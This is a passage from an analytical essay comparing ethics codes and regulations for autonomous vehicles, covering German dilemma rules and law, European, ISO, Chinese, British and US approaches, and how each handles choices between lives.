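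The commission had doubts about Rule 7 that do not appear in its wording. Property damage such as an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a big city's power grid could hurt more people than the original collision, so a vehicle would have to predict such consequences to minimise injuries consistently. The commission adopted the simple rule anyway because engineers could implement it and because it offered the greatest potential for reducing accidents in most cases. These are respectable reasons, but someone who reads only the twenty rules sees an unconditional ranking and cannot tell that the commission knew of exceptions when it adopted the rule.

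In its discussion, the commission also wanted protecting highly developed animals to take priority over preventing ordinary property damage when no person was at risk. Rule 7 omits this priority and mentions animals and property together without ranking them.

### Rule 8: a refusal to standardise

Rule 8 deals with "genuine dilemmatic decisions", such as a choice between one human life and another. According to the commission, such decisions depend on the particular situation and on people's unpredictable behaviour, so nobody can standardise them clearly or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question.

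One argument for this is Kirchmair's point about Kohler's and Welzel's examples, that a court's verdict on one person after the event is not an instruction for programmers. The commission adds that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, even if a court finds him not culpable.

The other argument is about self-determination. The commission imagined a driver on a hillside road who comes upon several children playing. In an ordinary car, he chooses whether to drive over the cliff or risk killing the children. In a highly automated car, a programmer or a learning system has made that choice in advance. Even if the programmer chose what nearly everyone considers right, somebody else has decided whether the driver dies. The commission also worried that the state would end up prescribing correct ethical conduct to its citizens.

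But the car on the hillside will brake, swerve or carry on whether or not anyone has standardised the decision, so if the rules leave it open, the manufacturer decides rather than the driver. The argument from self-determination is even weaker for a robotaxi, which has no driver whose freedom the rule could protect.

Rule 8 includes a useful warning not to treat the other rules as a complete program. Its only practical proposal is for an independent public agency to collect and process the lessons from accidents.

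### Rule 9: prohibitions, and a disagreement

Rule 9 consists of four sentences about unavoidable accidents:

- Any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, is strictly forbidden.
- "It is also prohibited to offset victims against one another."
- Programming that generally reduces the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who do not.

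The ban on personal features is the best-drafted rule in the code because it excludes certain inputs, which an inspector can look for in the software without having to agree on whom the car should hit. The commission could therefore impose it even in situations that, according to Rule 8, cannot be standardised. Compliance is also easy at present because, according to Hölzer, current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status. But the ban does not guarantee equal protection. Sensors detect small people less easily, so a car may protect children less well even if nobody has programmed it to give them lower priority.

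The ban on offsetting is harder to apply because the rule does not define "offset". The commission's reasons show why a definition would have been difficult. The commission began with the Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 judgment on the Aviation Security Act, which dealt with shooting down hijacked aircraft. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would reduce those sacrificed to mere instruments. The commission acknowledged that this position was controversial but wanted lawmakers to respect it.

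The commission then gave an opposing argument, that software which minimises the number of victims might be compatible with the constitution's guarantee of human dignity. When engineers program a car, nobody knows who its victims will be, so a program that "reduced the risk to every single road user in equal measure" was in everyone's interest beforehand, including those it later kills. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects the population but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

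The condition of equal measure is hard to meet. A car programmed to save the greater number would tend to favour people who travel in groups over those who walk or cycle alone. Suppose that everyone's risk is 10 in a million, and that this program lowers it to 5 for people in groups but raises it to 12 for people on their own. If the two groups are the same size, the average risk falls to 8.5, but people on their own have no self-interested reason to accept the program. Whether the vaccination argument works therefore depends on facts about traffic that the commission did not examine.

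The commission refused to conclude that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several. It classified killing or seriously injuring anyone with an AV as wrong without exception. To keep this from making AVs impossible to sell, it compared them to airbags. A death from a faulty airbag is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it.

The commission also suggested an exception for cases where several lives are already in immediate danger, when it might be reasonable to require the action that would lose the fewest lives. It admitted that it had not reached full consensus on this point and recommended further study.

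Rule 9 gives each side of this disagreement a sentence. Members who followed the Constitutional Court got a ban on offsetting, and those persuaded by the vaccination argument got a statement that programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The sentences are compatible on paper because "offset" is undefined and "may" commits nobody, but they conflict when a car has to act. If an AV cannot stop before hitting five people but could swerve towards one person on the pavement, swerving looks like a clear case of offsetting, yet it is also what a car programmed to reduce the number of injuries would do.

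The exception for lives already in danger does not settle the matter either, because it is unclear whether the person on the pavement is in danger before the car swerves. Kirchmair applies the exception to Kohler's driver, who will kill somebody whichever way he steers, though one could object that the people to the side are safe until he turns the wheel. Kirchmair concludes that the members could not agree on a consistent explanation of their rule.

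The last sentence of Rule 9 has a similar gap. A pedestrian on the pavement presumably takes no part in creating the risk, while the driver of another car does. The status of a cyclist, or of a passenger who has merely hailed a robotaxi, is less obvious. The commission also held that nobody may oblige a car's user to sacrifice his own life for others. If the only choice is between the user and a bystander, the car may not sacrifice the bystander but must give the user no less protection, and the rule offers no further guidance.

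### What parliament kept

The Autonomous Driving Act took effect in July 2021 and added a new section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. Under section 1e(2) no. 2, an AV must obey the traffic rules and have an accident-avoidance system that

- (a) aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- (b) takes account of the importance of different legal interests when harm to one or another is unavoidable, with human life as the highest priority; and
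- (c) gives no further weight to personal characteristics when danger to one human life or another is unavoidable.

The federal government gave its reasons in its 2021 bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*. It wanted to take account of the commission's main findings and to respect human dignity and the right to life. It considered detailed rules for individual dilemmas unworkable because any list would have gaps, and it thought an abstract rule would better give programmers a framework.

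A year later the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr (the transport ministry) added the technical requirements in a decree, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). The table shows what became of the four rules.

| The commission's rule | In the Act or the decree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 2: reduce harm until none remains | Act: the system must aim to avoid and reduce harm | Kept |
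| Rule 2: license AVs only if they cause less harm than human drivers | Decree: an AV must not significantly increase the usual danger of traffic in its area | Narrowed |
| Rule 7: life first, and accept damage to animals or property to prevent injury | Act: life first, and other interests according to their importance | Narrowed |
| Rule 8: choices between lives resist standardisation | No provision, but the government used a similar argument for keeping the law abstract | Kept only as a reason |
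| Rule 9: no distinction by personal features | Act: no weighting by personal characteristics | Kept |
| Rule 9: no offsetting | No provision | Dropped |
| Rule 9: programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | No provision | Dropped |
| Rule 9: those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved | Decree: people outside the AV must not rank below its occupants | Narrowed |

Some of these changes are easy to miss. The commission wanted AVs to do less harm than human drivers, but under the decree a local authority can approve an operating area if the AV adds no significant danger to what is normal there. For the vehicle's own permit, its operation must not endanger anyone's life or health, a condition no car could meet if the authorities took it literally. The Act also ranks human life above everything else but does not mention injuries. German lawyers would hardly rank property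 damage above injury, but developers have to infer this from the Act, whereas Rule 7 stated it explicitly.

One change strengthened the ban on weighting people by personal characteristics. In the German text, letter (b) refers to harm and letter (c) to *Gefährdung*, or endangerment, so the ban applies when lives are at risk, even if no one is certain to die. This suits a planner because it works only with probabilities.

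### The Mercedes remark and the rule that answered it

Kirchmair traces the Mercedes representative's announcement that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first to press coverage from October 2016. The commission had held its first meeting less than three weeks earlier, with a member of Daimler's board present. It eventually addressed the issue in the unclear sentence about not sacrificing the uninvolved. The decree of June 2022 addressed it in law through the provision on occupants, which Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule".

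The provision applies when an AV can save its occupants from mortal danger only by endangering the lives of others. In that case, the AV must not put the protection of its occupants above the protection of those others. The provision covers both other road users and uninvolved third parties, so the ministry avoided the commission's problem of defining who is involved. But it also gave up the special protection that the commission had wanted for bystanders. A car may treat everyone equally or put people outside it first, and the only illegal ranking is the one the Mercedes representative described, which puts occupants first.

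What would a breach look like? Take again the AV between the truck and the pedestrian, where the pedestrian's and the passenger's risks were 8 and 6 in a million on the path nearer the truck, and 16 and 3 on the other. Suppose the planner multiplies the pedestrian's risk by a weight w, adds the passenger's, and picks the lower total:

8w + 6 compared with 16w + 3

The totals are equal at w = 0.375, so planners with weights of 1 and 0.5 both keep nearer the truck, although the second counts the pedestrian as half a passenger. An observer on the street could not tell the two apart. If the provision applies to such small everyday risks, which is uncertain, an inspector would have to examine the software to find the breach. Under the decree, manufacturers must give the Federal Motor Transport Authority access to software and algorithms on request, and the authority must revoke the permit of vehicles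 that no longer meet the requirements.

A harder case has four people in the car and one pedestrian outside. A planner that gives everyone equal weight will protect the four and endanger the pedestrian. One can argue that the car has not ranked her lower, since her life counts for as much as any single occupant's, or that it has sacrificed her to protect its customers. The answer depends on whether the car may consider how many people are at risk, and neither the Act nor the decree settles that.

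### The silence on numbers

Kirchmair's main criticism of the German law is this omission. He argues that it leaves the decision to manufacturers, who are free to choose as long as they observe the few rules there are. He assesses the alternatives against the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights. A state that forbids counting lives lets the larger group die when cars could have saved it, while a state that requires counting is responsible for the deaths in the smaller group. Choosing at random would lead to more deaths in the long run than counting. In his view, every option needs a justification, including leaving the question unregulated. He also thinks that a law for machines has to contain numbers, because software cannot follow a general phrase as a human driver can.

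The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr set numerical limits for some driving behaviour in its decree, but not for how much danger an AV may impose on one person for the sake of another. For example, an AV carrying standing passengers may not normally accelerate at more than 2.4 metres per second squared, and when giving way it must stay more than three seconds from a collision with whoever has priority.

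The defence of the law's silence rests on human dignity, which the first article of the German constitution declares inviolable. If parliament ordered cars to hit the smaller group, the state would be deciding in advance that some innocent people should die for others, which the Constitutional Court did not allow even for a hijacked plane. Leaving the question open avoids such an order. Kirchmair himself finds the legislature's restraint understandable in view of German history, the Kantian tradition and the constitution.

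This defence explains why the law contains no duty to save the greater number, but not why parliament left out the ban on offsetting, which dignity would seem to require. Parliament may have thought the ban unnecessary because the constitution already binds the licensing authority. But since fourteen experts could not agree on nearly the same question, a developer cannot work out from the constitution whether adding up several people's risks counts as offsetting.

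Kirchmair also disputes the comparison with the hijacked plane. Shooting it down means almost certain death for everyone on board, whereas a car's software compares chances of collision and injury. He cites the Finogenov case, in which the European Court of Human Rights found that Russian forces did not violate hostages' right to life by using gas to end the siege of a Moscow theatre. The hostages' real chance of survival was decisive. As Kirchmair concedes, the gas was also meant to rescue the hostages. A pedestrian gains nothing when a car swerves towards her, so the precedent supports him only in part. He also has support from Hilgendorf, who chaired the commission's group on unavoidable harm. Hilgendorf suspects that the idea of one life weighing as much as many can survive only while such decisions "remain textbook fictions".

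Hölzer thinks cars should brake by default until they can handle the uncertainty of swerving, which would avoid most of the problem. Before swerving could be justified, a car would have to predict how everyone nearby will react, and a car that leaves the road may lose grip, roll over or hit something it has not detected. He also questions the evidence that the public wants cars to save the greater number. In a 2025 book, Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo reported that 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's participants still preferred this when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer reads the study's supplementary data as showing that 81.6% chose equal treatment. If Hölzer is right, much of Kirchmair's argument from public opinion fails, and the preference for saving more lives is less robust than most of the literature assumes.

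The decree partly fits Hölzer's proposal. The duty to avoid collisions requires only emergency braking and swerves that endanger nobody, so an AV that brakes in its lane and still hits five people has not breached it. But the decree also requires the AV to weigh the risks to all affected legal interests and to choose a manoeuvre that matches the result. A manufacturer whose car swerved towards one person to spare five could cite that requirement. Braking by default also affects how many people are at risk, since it leaves the five in the AV's path. The rule is sound while predictions are poor, but it will become harder to defend as they improve.

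### Changes in 2026

Parliament has since amended the framework, apparently without changing these choices. On 26 March 2026 it passed the *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundestag, 2026). The government's stated aims were digital driving and vehicle papers, digital parking control, less bureaucracy and support for autonomous driving. An act of 12 May 2026, probably the same one, amended the decree. The amended decree still contains the provision on occupants and refers to section 1e(2) no. 2 as the standard for weighing risks.

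Few vehicles have operated under these rules in regular service. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, says that the move from trials to regular operation has stalled in Germany while other countries advance faster. Vehicles in trials may not have to meet all the ethical rules. A company applying for a trial permit has to take section 1e(2) into account in its development plan, but the authority can exempt trial vehicles from section 1e and from most of the decree, including the provision on occupants.

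### A drafting test

The German case suggests asking what would breach a proposed rule, what the rule outranks, and what it leaves open.

| Rule | What would breach it | What it outranks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life before property (Rule 7) | Saving property at the cost of an injury | Property and animals | Damage to property that later injures people |
| No weighting by personal characteristics | A lower or higher weight for someone's age or gender | Any benefit expected from such a weighting | Unequal protection that results from poor detection |
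| No offsetting (Rule 9) | Unclear, since "offset" has no definition | The wish to save more people | Whether software may add up the risks to several people |
| Occupants not before others (decree) | A lower weight for a person outside the car | The manufacturer's interest in protecting its customers | One person outside against several inside |

A rule fails the test if nobody can describe a breach, because then a developer cannot follow it and a regulator cannot enforce it. A rule can pass and still leave a question open, as most of these do. Its drafters should then name the question and state who will decide it.

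The ban on offsetting could have been worded differently, for example: "An AV must not steer towards a person outside its path in order to spare a larger number of people in its path." The opposite view could be stated just as clearly: "If every trajectory endangers lives, an AV must take the one with the fewest expected deaths." A developer could follow either rule, but judging by the commission's own account of its discussions, its members could not have agreed on either.

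## Choosing what kind of code to publish

After settling the wording of a rule, drafters still have to decide what kind of document to put it in. The German commission wrote its twenty rules as advice to a government, and parliament turned some of them into law. Elsewhere, expert groups have written recommendations for industry, a standards body has published a procedure, a Chinese ministry has issued guidelines, and the British government has drafted a statement that a minister must consult before letting an AV onto the road. These documents all put people's safety near the top, and they differ mainly in who has to read them and what happens to a company that ignores them.

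### Advice to several readers at once

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) is the report of a European Commission expert group of fourteen independent members, which finished its work in June 2020. Bonnefon, who chaired the group, had also worked on the Moral Machine. The report is written for manufacturers and operators, policymakers, and researchers. Each of its twenty recommendations has a summary of a few lines, followed by a longer text on what each kind of reader should do. The first six recommendations deal with road safety and the other fourteen with privacy, fairness, explanations and responsibility, so most of the document is about how companies should conduct themselves and little of it is about driving.

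The longer texts are stricter than the summaries suggest. The summary of Recommendation 1 calls for AVs to reduce physical harm and for good methods of proving that they do. The full text also requires that no category of road user, such as cyclists or pedestrians, face more risk from AVs than from conventional driving, and it does not allow less congestion or pollution to make up for more injuries. The requirement applies to each new model and each software update, so a manufacturer cannot use a good average to hide a bad update. The AVs in the invented city met the German requirement for a positive balance of risks, but they would fail Recommendation 1 because they raised pedestrian deaths from 40 to 50.

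Recommendation 5 goes further and treats AVs as a chance to correct existing inequalities. It compares each group's share of the harm with its share of the time spent on the roads. Suppose that cyclists account for 5% of the hours and 15% of the deaths, a ratio of 3, while car occupants account for 80% of the hours and 60% of the deaths, a ratio of 0.75. Policymakers could then require manufacturers to show how their vehicles lower the cyclists' ratio, for example by slowing near cyclists or leaving them more room. The vehicles may leave other people less room in return, as long as the total harm to those people does not rise.

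Because that limit applies to totals, an AV could accept slightly more risk for its passenger while overtaking a cyclist if its quick reactions reduced the passenger's risk by more elsewhere. Bonnefon and colleagues see this as correcting an inequality that human drivers helped to create, and deny that it would value cyclists' safety more highly than other people's. An engineer would probably implement either idea the same way, by giving the cyclist's risk a heavier weight.

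The recommendations bind nobody. Apart from the parts that restate existing law, such as data protection, a manufacturer could ignore all twenty without penalty.

A year later, a committee of AI4People, a European initiative on the ethics of AI, tried to make such advice easier to use. Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *AI4People*, started from seven requirements for trustworthy AI that another European expert group had set in 2019. Under most of them, they gave separate recommendations for companies and policymakers. On human control, for instance, companies should let the driver override the system at any time up to Level 3, and at Level 4 only when this does not undermine the vehicle's safety mechanisms. At Level 5, companies need not provide an override, partly because the people in the car may be out of practice or unable to drive. Policymakers should define which overrides are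 legitimate.

An engineer could start on some of the tasks in the company lists the next day. One is to test whether the vehicle's AI performs worse for people of a particular skin tone, gender or age. Lütge and colleagues cite a study in which detection systems were less likely to recognise pedestrians with darker skin, and another in which Black pedestrians at crossings waited 32% longer than white ones for drivers to let them cross. A system trained on those drivers' behaviour could reproduce the same bias. The German ban on weighting people by personal characteristics would arguably not cover either fault, or the poor detection of children.

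Separate lists make it easier for readers to find their own duties, but also easier to leave the hard questions to someone else. Lütge and colleagues accept that no technology can maximise everyone's fundamental rights at once, and leave policymakers to decide which rights come first in particular situations. They hoped that companies and regulators would use the lists as a checklist and perhaps base a certificate on them, but the committee had no power to require this.

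### A standard for the process

A company that wants a standard to certify against can turn to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose standards manufacturers use worldwide. ISO 39003, *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), is a 44-page document that guides a company through making its own ethical decisions but sets no requirements for what the company should decide.

The framework's four elements are purpose, values, principles and process. The purpose is to make traffic safer for everyone. ISO recommends the universal values of the United Nations, such as human dignity, and an existing set of principles written for AI, but countries and companies may substitute their own. Process covers the company's governance and daily work.

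Designers then turn the values and principles into maxims. In Kant's ethics, a maxim is the general rule on which a person acts, such as "I break a promise whenever keeping it is inconvenient". The standard has clauses on how to construct and evaluate maxims for a vehicle, even though its scope excludes guidance on methodology. Designers derive "driving action policies" from these maxims. Each policy is a statement that the software must find true before the vehicle acts, so it limits what the planner may do. For example, a company might write that the vehicle may overtake a cyclist only if it can leave at least 1.5 metres between them. The standard lists situations that need such policies, including lane changes, yielding to ambulances and unavoidable collisions with other road users.

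An assessor can afterwards check the company's work, including whether a board member champions ethics, whether staff get training, and whether project budgets leave room for ethics. The assessor may use a different ethical framework from the designers' but must name it.

This procedure would not settle the dispute that the German commission could not resolve. One company could forbid its vehicles to steer towards a bystander to spare a larger number, and another could require the trajectory with the fewest expected deaths. If both documented their reasons properly, both could certify themselves. That makes the standard useless to a pedestrian who wants to know what the vehicle will do. It still has some value to a regulator, because each company has had to write down a rule that it might otherwise have left implicit in the planner's weights. An international body whose members disagree about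 counting lives probably could not have agreed on more.

Two other choices make the ISO standard less useful. It applies only to Level 5 vehicles, so it doesn't cover today's robotaxis, which are Level 4. Members of the public also have to pay ISO to read it.

### Guidelines that follow the level of automation

China's Ministry of Science and Technology chose to cover the cars people already drive in its ethical guidelines for research and development in driving automation, released on 23 July 2025. *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang, 2025) reports that the guidelines address developers, manufacturers and users, and cover driver assistance as well as automated driving. Most systems then on the Chinese market were at Level 2, according to *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* (Li, 2025).

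The guidelines put the protection of human life first, inside and outside the vehicle, and assign responsibility by level of automation. Up to Level 2, the human driver is responsible. At Levels 3 and 4, it may be the driver, the developer or the manufacturer, depending on the circumstances. At Level 5, the automated system is generally responsible. Li adds that fully automated vehicles must match or exceed humans in driving skill and ethical standards.

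This division of duties prevents a Level 2 driver from blaming the car, which is useful in a country with many Level 2 cars. It is less useful for robotaxis, because "depending on the circumstances" doesn't settle who is responsible for a Level 4 vehicle. The Level 5 provision is stranger, because a driving system has no money to compensate a victim and cannot stand trial.

Courts and other authorities have since filled some of these gaps. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to the country's rules that its compiler keeps up to date, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes in September 2026. Under the opinion, judges are to determine compensation for crashes under the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law, and victims can still bring claims against manufacturers and sellers whose defective vehicles cause a crash. A mandatory safety standard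 for Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect in July 2027.

Profit's *China issues ethical rules for autonomous driving technology* reports that the ministry also told developers to avoid false claims in research publications. Honesty matters for road safety because a driver who overestimates a Level 2 system may stop watching the road. Wang quotes Gong Ke, a member of the national committee's group on AI ethics, who worries that competition will tempt companies to exaggerate what their systems can do and to conceal risks. The court's opinion goes beyond research and provides remedies for misleading statements about a vehicle's level of automation or its performance, so buyers no longer have to rely on a guideline alone.

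A separate Chinese regulation covers the companies' internal procedures. The draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires organisations that create AI systems to set up an ethics review committee or hire one. China released the final trial version in April 2026.

### Britain's ten principles

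Unlike all of these, the British draft has a role in law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle for use without a human watching the road only if it passes the self-driving test, meaning it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act defines "safely" as "to an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The statement of safety principles is meant to guide the decision about what is acceptable.

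The Department for Transport published its draft on 17 June 2026. Its ten principles are, in shortened form, that self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code;
2. maintain control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt to road and weather conditions;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety in Great Britain for all;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
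8. interact safely with emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design; and
10. take account of the territory where they operate.

Each principle has a sentence or two of explanation, and the whole list is under 500 words. For example, Principle 10 requires a company that compares its vehicle with human drivers to use data from comparable places and from sober, attentive, law-abiding British drivers.

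The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to the statement when deciding whether a vehicle passes the test, and must report every year on how well the vehicles in use meet it. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the statement may also influence which incidents the regulator investigates and what sanctions follow. The company responsible for an authorised vehicle must ensure that the vehicle complies. But "particular regard" is weaker than a duty to refuse, so a minister could authorise a vehicle that does poorly on one principle if there were good reasons.

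Most of the principles describe behaviour. The department took five themes from what members of the public and respondents to its call for evidence had said about good driving: control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. It focused on behaviour because the authorities can test it before a vehicle has driven enough miles to produce meaningful crash statistics. British officials have already adapted driving examiners' assessment framework for AVs, initially for pilot services. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering something similar for lane-keeping systems, defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. This gives testers a far more specific driver to compare a vehicle with.

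The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, AVs as a whole will be as safe as such drivers. This inference is the weakest part of the approach. A driving examiner can learn a lot about a person in forty minutes because someone who handles one junction well will usually handle the next, but software may handle a thousand junctions well and then misread a reflection that would not trouble any human. The department writes that AVs may drive differently from people and bring different risks.

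A second problem is that the ten principles have no order of priority. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind an AV waiting at a red light. Crossing the stop line would let the ambulance through but break the law. Under Principle 1, the AV should stay, but under Principle 8 it should interact safely with emergency services. For such conflicts, the European group's Recommendation 4 proposed that policymakers either change the traffic rule, let a human decide whether to break it, or let the vehicle break it and explain the decision afterwards. Comfort and efficiency would never count as reasons for breaking the rule. A similar sentence would fit easily into the British draft.

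Principle 6 matters most for how risk is distributed, but it is loosely worded. Its heading is a promise of better safety "for all". According to the explanation beneath it, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which seems to allow a proportionate one. In its commentary, the department writes that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group. The extra pedestrian deaths in the invented city would violate the commentary and probably the heading, but the explanation might allow them if ministers thought the fall in total deaths justified them.

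The department also left explainability, cyber security, software updates and passengers' seatbelts out of the statement because it considered other parts of the legal framework a better place for them. Some respondents had suggested "transparent and risk-based decision taking" as a behaviour specific to AVs, but no principle covers it. A company can therefore satisfy the statement without disclosing how its planner balances a passenger's risk against a pedestrian's.

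### How good a human driver?

The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, considered three standards in their review of AV law: a careful and competent driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that AVs should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about which standard to use. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) summarises a later consultation, in which 56% favoured the careful and competent driver standard and 39% were against it.

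The Act sets the careful and competent driver only as a minimum, so the Department for Transport could have asked for more. It chose not to, arguing in the consultation document that nobody has defined a higher standard or shown how to measure one. That is true, but the department concedes in the same document that the call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either. If officials can turn one undefined standard into a list of behaviours, they could presumably do the same with another. Someone at the public workshops suggested using the advanced driving test, and other participants liked the idea.

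The argument from international rules is better. The United Nations rules on automated driving systems, now Regulation No. 185, require them to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A stricter British standard would add requirements that manufacturers do not face elsewhere, and could delay vehicles that would save lives. The weight of this argument depends on how long the delay would be and how much safer the stricter standard would make the vehicles. One respondent also feared that overly cautious AVs would provoke people to drive aggressively.

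To show that AVs can drive more safely than the average human, the department cites Waymo's finding that its vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. The finding also weakens the case for the lower standard, since a company that already performs so well would have little trouble meeting a higher one. The department adds that the result comes from one company in another country.

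Two respondents to the 2026 consultation disagreed about how ambitious the draft's standard should be, but both found it hard to see how anyone would apply it. CIHT, the Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation, rejected the standard because it wants AVs to be better than a careful and competent driver. It also asked for more detail on how the minister will apply the principles. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supported the draft on behalf of the transport technology industry, but called for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence.

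Cycling UK had objected to an earlier version on legal grounds. Its *Self-driving vehicles* points out that the phrase "competent and careful driver" already appears in the definitions of careless and dangerous driving, where the charity considers it "hugely problematic". If an AV standard uses the same phrase, courts may interpret it as they already do in those cases.

The Institute of the Motor Industry complained that the draft sets no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate AVs after authorisation, Salisbury (2026) reports in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*. A vehicle that drove well in its test may drive badly after a mechanic refits a sensor at the wrong angle. The department would probably answer that the statement is about whether a vehicle passes the self-driving test and that other rules can deal with workshops.

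The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The government's press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), described the bar as "high" because AVs must do better than the average human driver. MPs debated AV regulation on 25 November, and the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that the authorities would keep monitoring vehicles once they were on the road. The statement is still a draft, and the government plans to lay it before Parliament for approval in 2027.

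### One emergency under five codes

The emergency that exposed the conflict in Germany's Rule 9, with five people in the AV's lane and one on the pavement, is a good case for comparing the codes.

Under European Recommendation 6, the inspector would look at what happened before the emergency. If the vehicle had followed the other recommendations, including fair distribution of risk, and nobody could reasonably have prevented the situation, its behaviour is acceptable by default. Bonnefon and colleagues chose this approach because it is hard to identify exactly when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma. An inspector can also check a record of speeds and distances more easily than a moral judgement. But a developer cannot use this approach to decide what to program. Recommendation 5 does not help either, because it distributes risk between categories of road user, and all six people here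 are pedestrians. The group also warns that it may be impermissible to let a vehicle actively choose to hit a specific individual, which suggests that the AV should stay in its lane.

Lütge and colleagues want to move away from the debate about dilemmas altogether. They would permit a "responsible balancing" of risks at all times, based on factors such as the type of road user, the speed and the angle of impact. Since they want the balancing to reduce the number of injuries, they would probably permit the swerve. They would not require it, so a company whose car stayed in its lane would not be in breach. Under ISO 39003, the company would decide for itself and document its reasons.

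Under the Chinese guidelines, the system should minimise harm to people in unavoidable accidents. Similarly, under the British Principle 6, the vehicle "should seek to minimise the potential for harm" when risks occur. Taken literally, both favour hitting one person rather than five. Principle 1 would not settle the choice, because the Highway Code forbids driving on the pavement except in emergencies.

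The British drafters probably did not mean to take sides on offsetting, since none of the ten principles mentions dilemmas. But "minimise harm" comes closer to an instruction to count lives than anything the German commission could agree on. It may have got into the draft so easily because it sounds uncontroversial. If the government does not intend vehicles to count lives, it could add that a vehicle should not steer towards someone who was not already in danger.

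### Leaving it to companies

The United States briefly asked companies to explain such choices themselves. The federal policy on automated vehicles of September 2016 invited manufacturers to submit a safety assessment covering fifteen items, including ethical considerations. It noted that safety, mobility and obeying the law can conflict, and that protecting one person may endanger another. It called on companies to openly develop methods of resolving these conflicts, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users.

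A year later, new federal guidance replaced the fifteen items with twelve and dropped ethical considerations, along with privacy and registration. The federal government has since moved further towards removing obstacles. The framework that the Department of Transportation announced in April 2025 prioritised the safety of AVs already in operation, fewer regulatory barriers to innovation, and commercial deployment.

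The 2016 item was voluntary and did not prescribe any decision, so removing it did not legalise anything. But a company that answered it would have had to put its approach in writing, and outsiders could have compared the answers. That single item offered much the same benefit as the 44 pages of ISO 39003.

Companies have volunteered little of this information. In 2021, Andreia Martinho and colleagues published a study of official reports from companies permitted to test AVs in California. The reports covered many ethical issues, especially safety and cyber security, but made only a few indirect references to trolley-type dilemmas. Companies seemed to prefer designs that kept their legal liability low by following rules and avoiding collisions.

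More recently, according to the Department for Transport, Waymo has published figures showing 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers have, and 82% fewer that injure cyclists or motorcyclists. Separate figures for each group are more useful than a single total because they can show whether one group is worse off, as Recommendation 1 requires. They also give pedestrians a better reason to trust the vehicles than a statement of values would.

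Safety statistics cannot show how a planner weighs one person's risk against another's. A car with excellent sensors could cut pedestrian injuries by 92% even if its planner gave a pedestrian's risk half the weight of a passenger's, and with equal weights it might cut them by more. Companies have a reason to stay silent about these weights. In 2016 Mercedes made a remark about putting occupants first, and in 2022 a German decree forbade AVs to rank their occupants above other people whose lives they would endanger. The episode is unlikely to have encouraged other companies to publish their own rankings.

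### Matching the code to its readers

| Code | Addressed to | Form | Choices between lives | After a breach | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German commission, 2017 | Government and parliament | Twenty rules with a published discussion | Conflicting sentences on offsetting | Nothing, until parliament makes a law | Readers can check the reasons |
| European expert group, 2020 | Manufacturers, policymakers and researchers | Twenty recommendations with detailed texts | Acceptable by default after proper risk management | Nothing | Precise about which groups may bear more risk |
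| AI4People, 2021 | Companies and policymakers separately | Lists under seven requirements | Balancing of risks allowed | Nothing | Engineers can act on it directly |
| ISO 39003, 2023 | Mainly designers and manufacturers | 44-page procedure, for sale | Each company writes its own rule | The company cannot claim compliance | Usable in countries that disagree about ethics |
| Chinese guidelines, 2025 | Developers, manufacturers and users | General principles, with responsibility by level | Minimise harm to people | Depends on other laws | Covers the driver assistance that people already use |
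| British draft, 2026 | Transport secretary, and through the test, companies | Ten short principles | Minimise the potential for harm | Counts against authorisation, and may lead to sanctions | Affects a decision that someone has to make |
| US federal item, 2016–2017 | Companies | One item out of fifteen | Companies explain their own approach | Nothing | Cheap, and makes companies' answers comparable |

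For a regulator with an application to decide, the British type is clearly the most useful. A company does not have to act on the European recommendations, but it cannot put an AV on British roads without passing a test to which the principles apply. This advantage comes from the Act rather than the principles' wording, so it would remain if they were better written.

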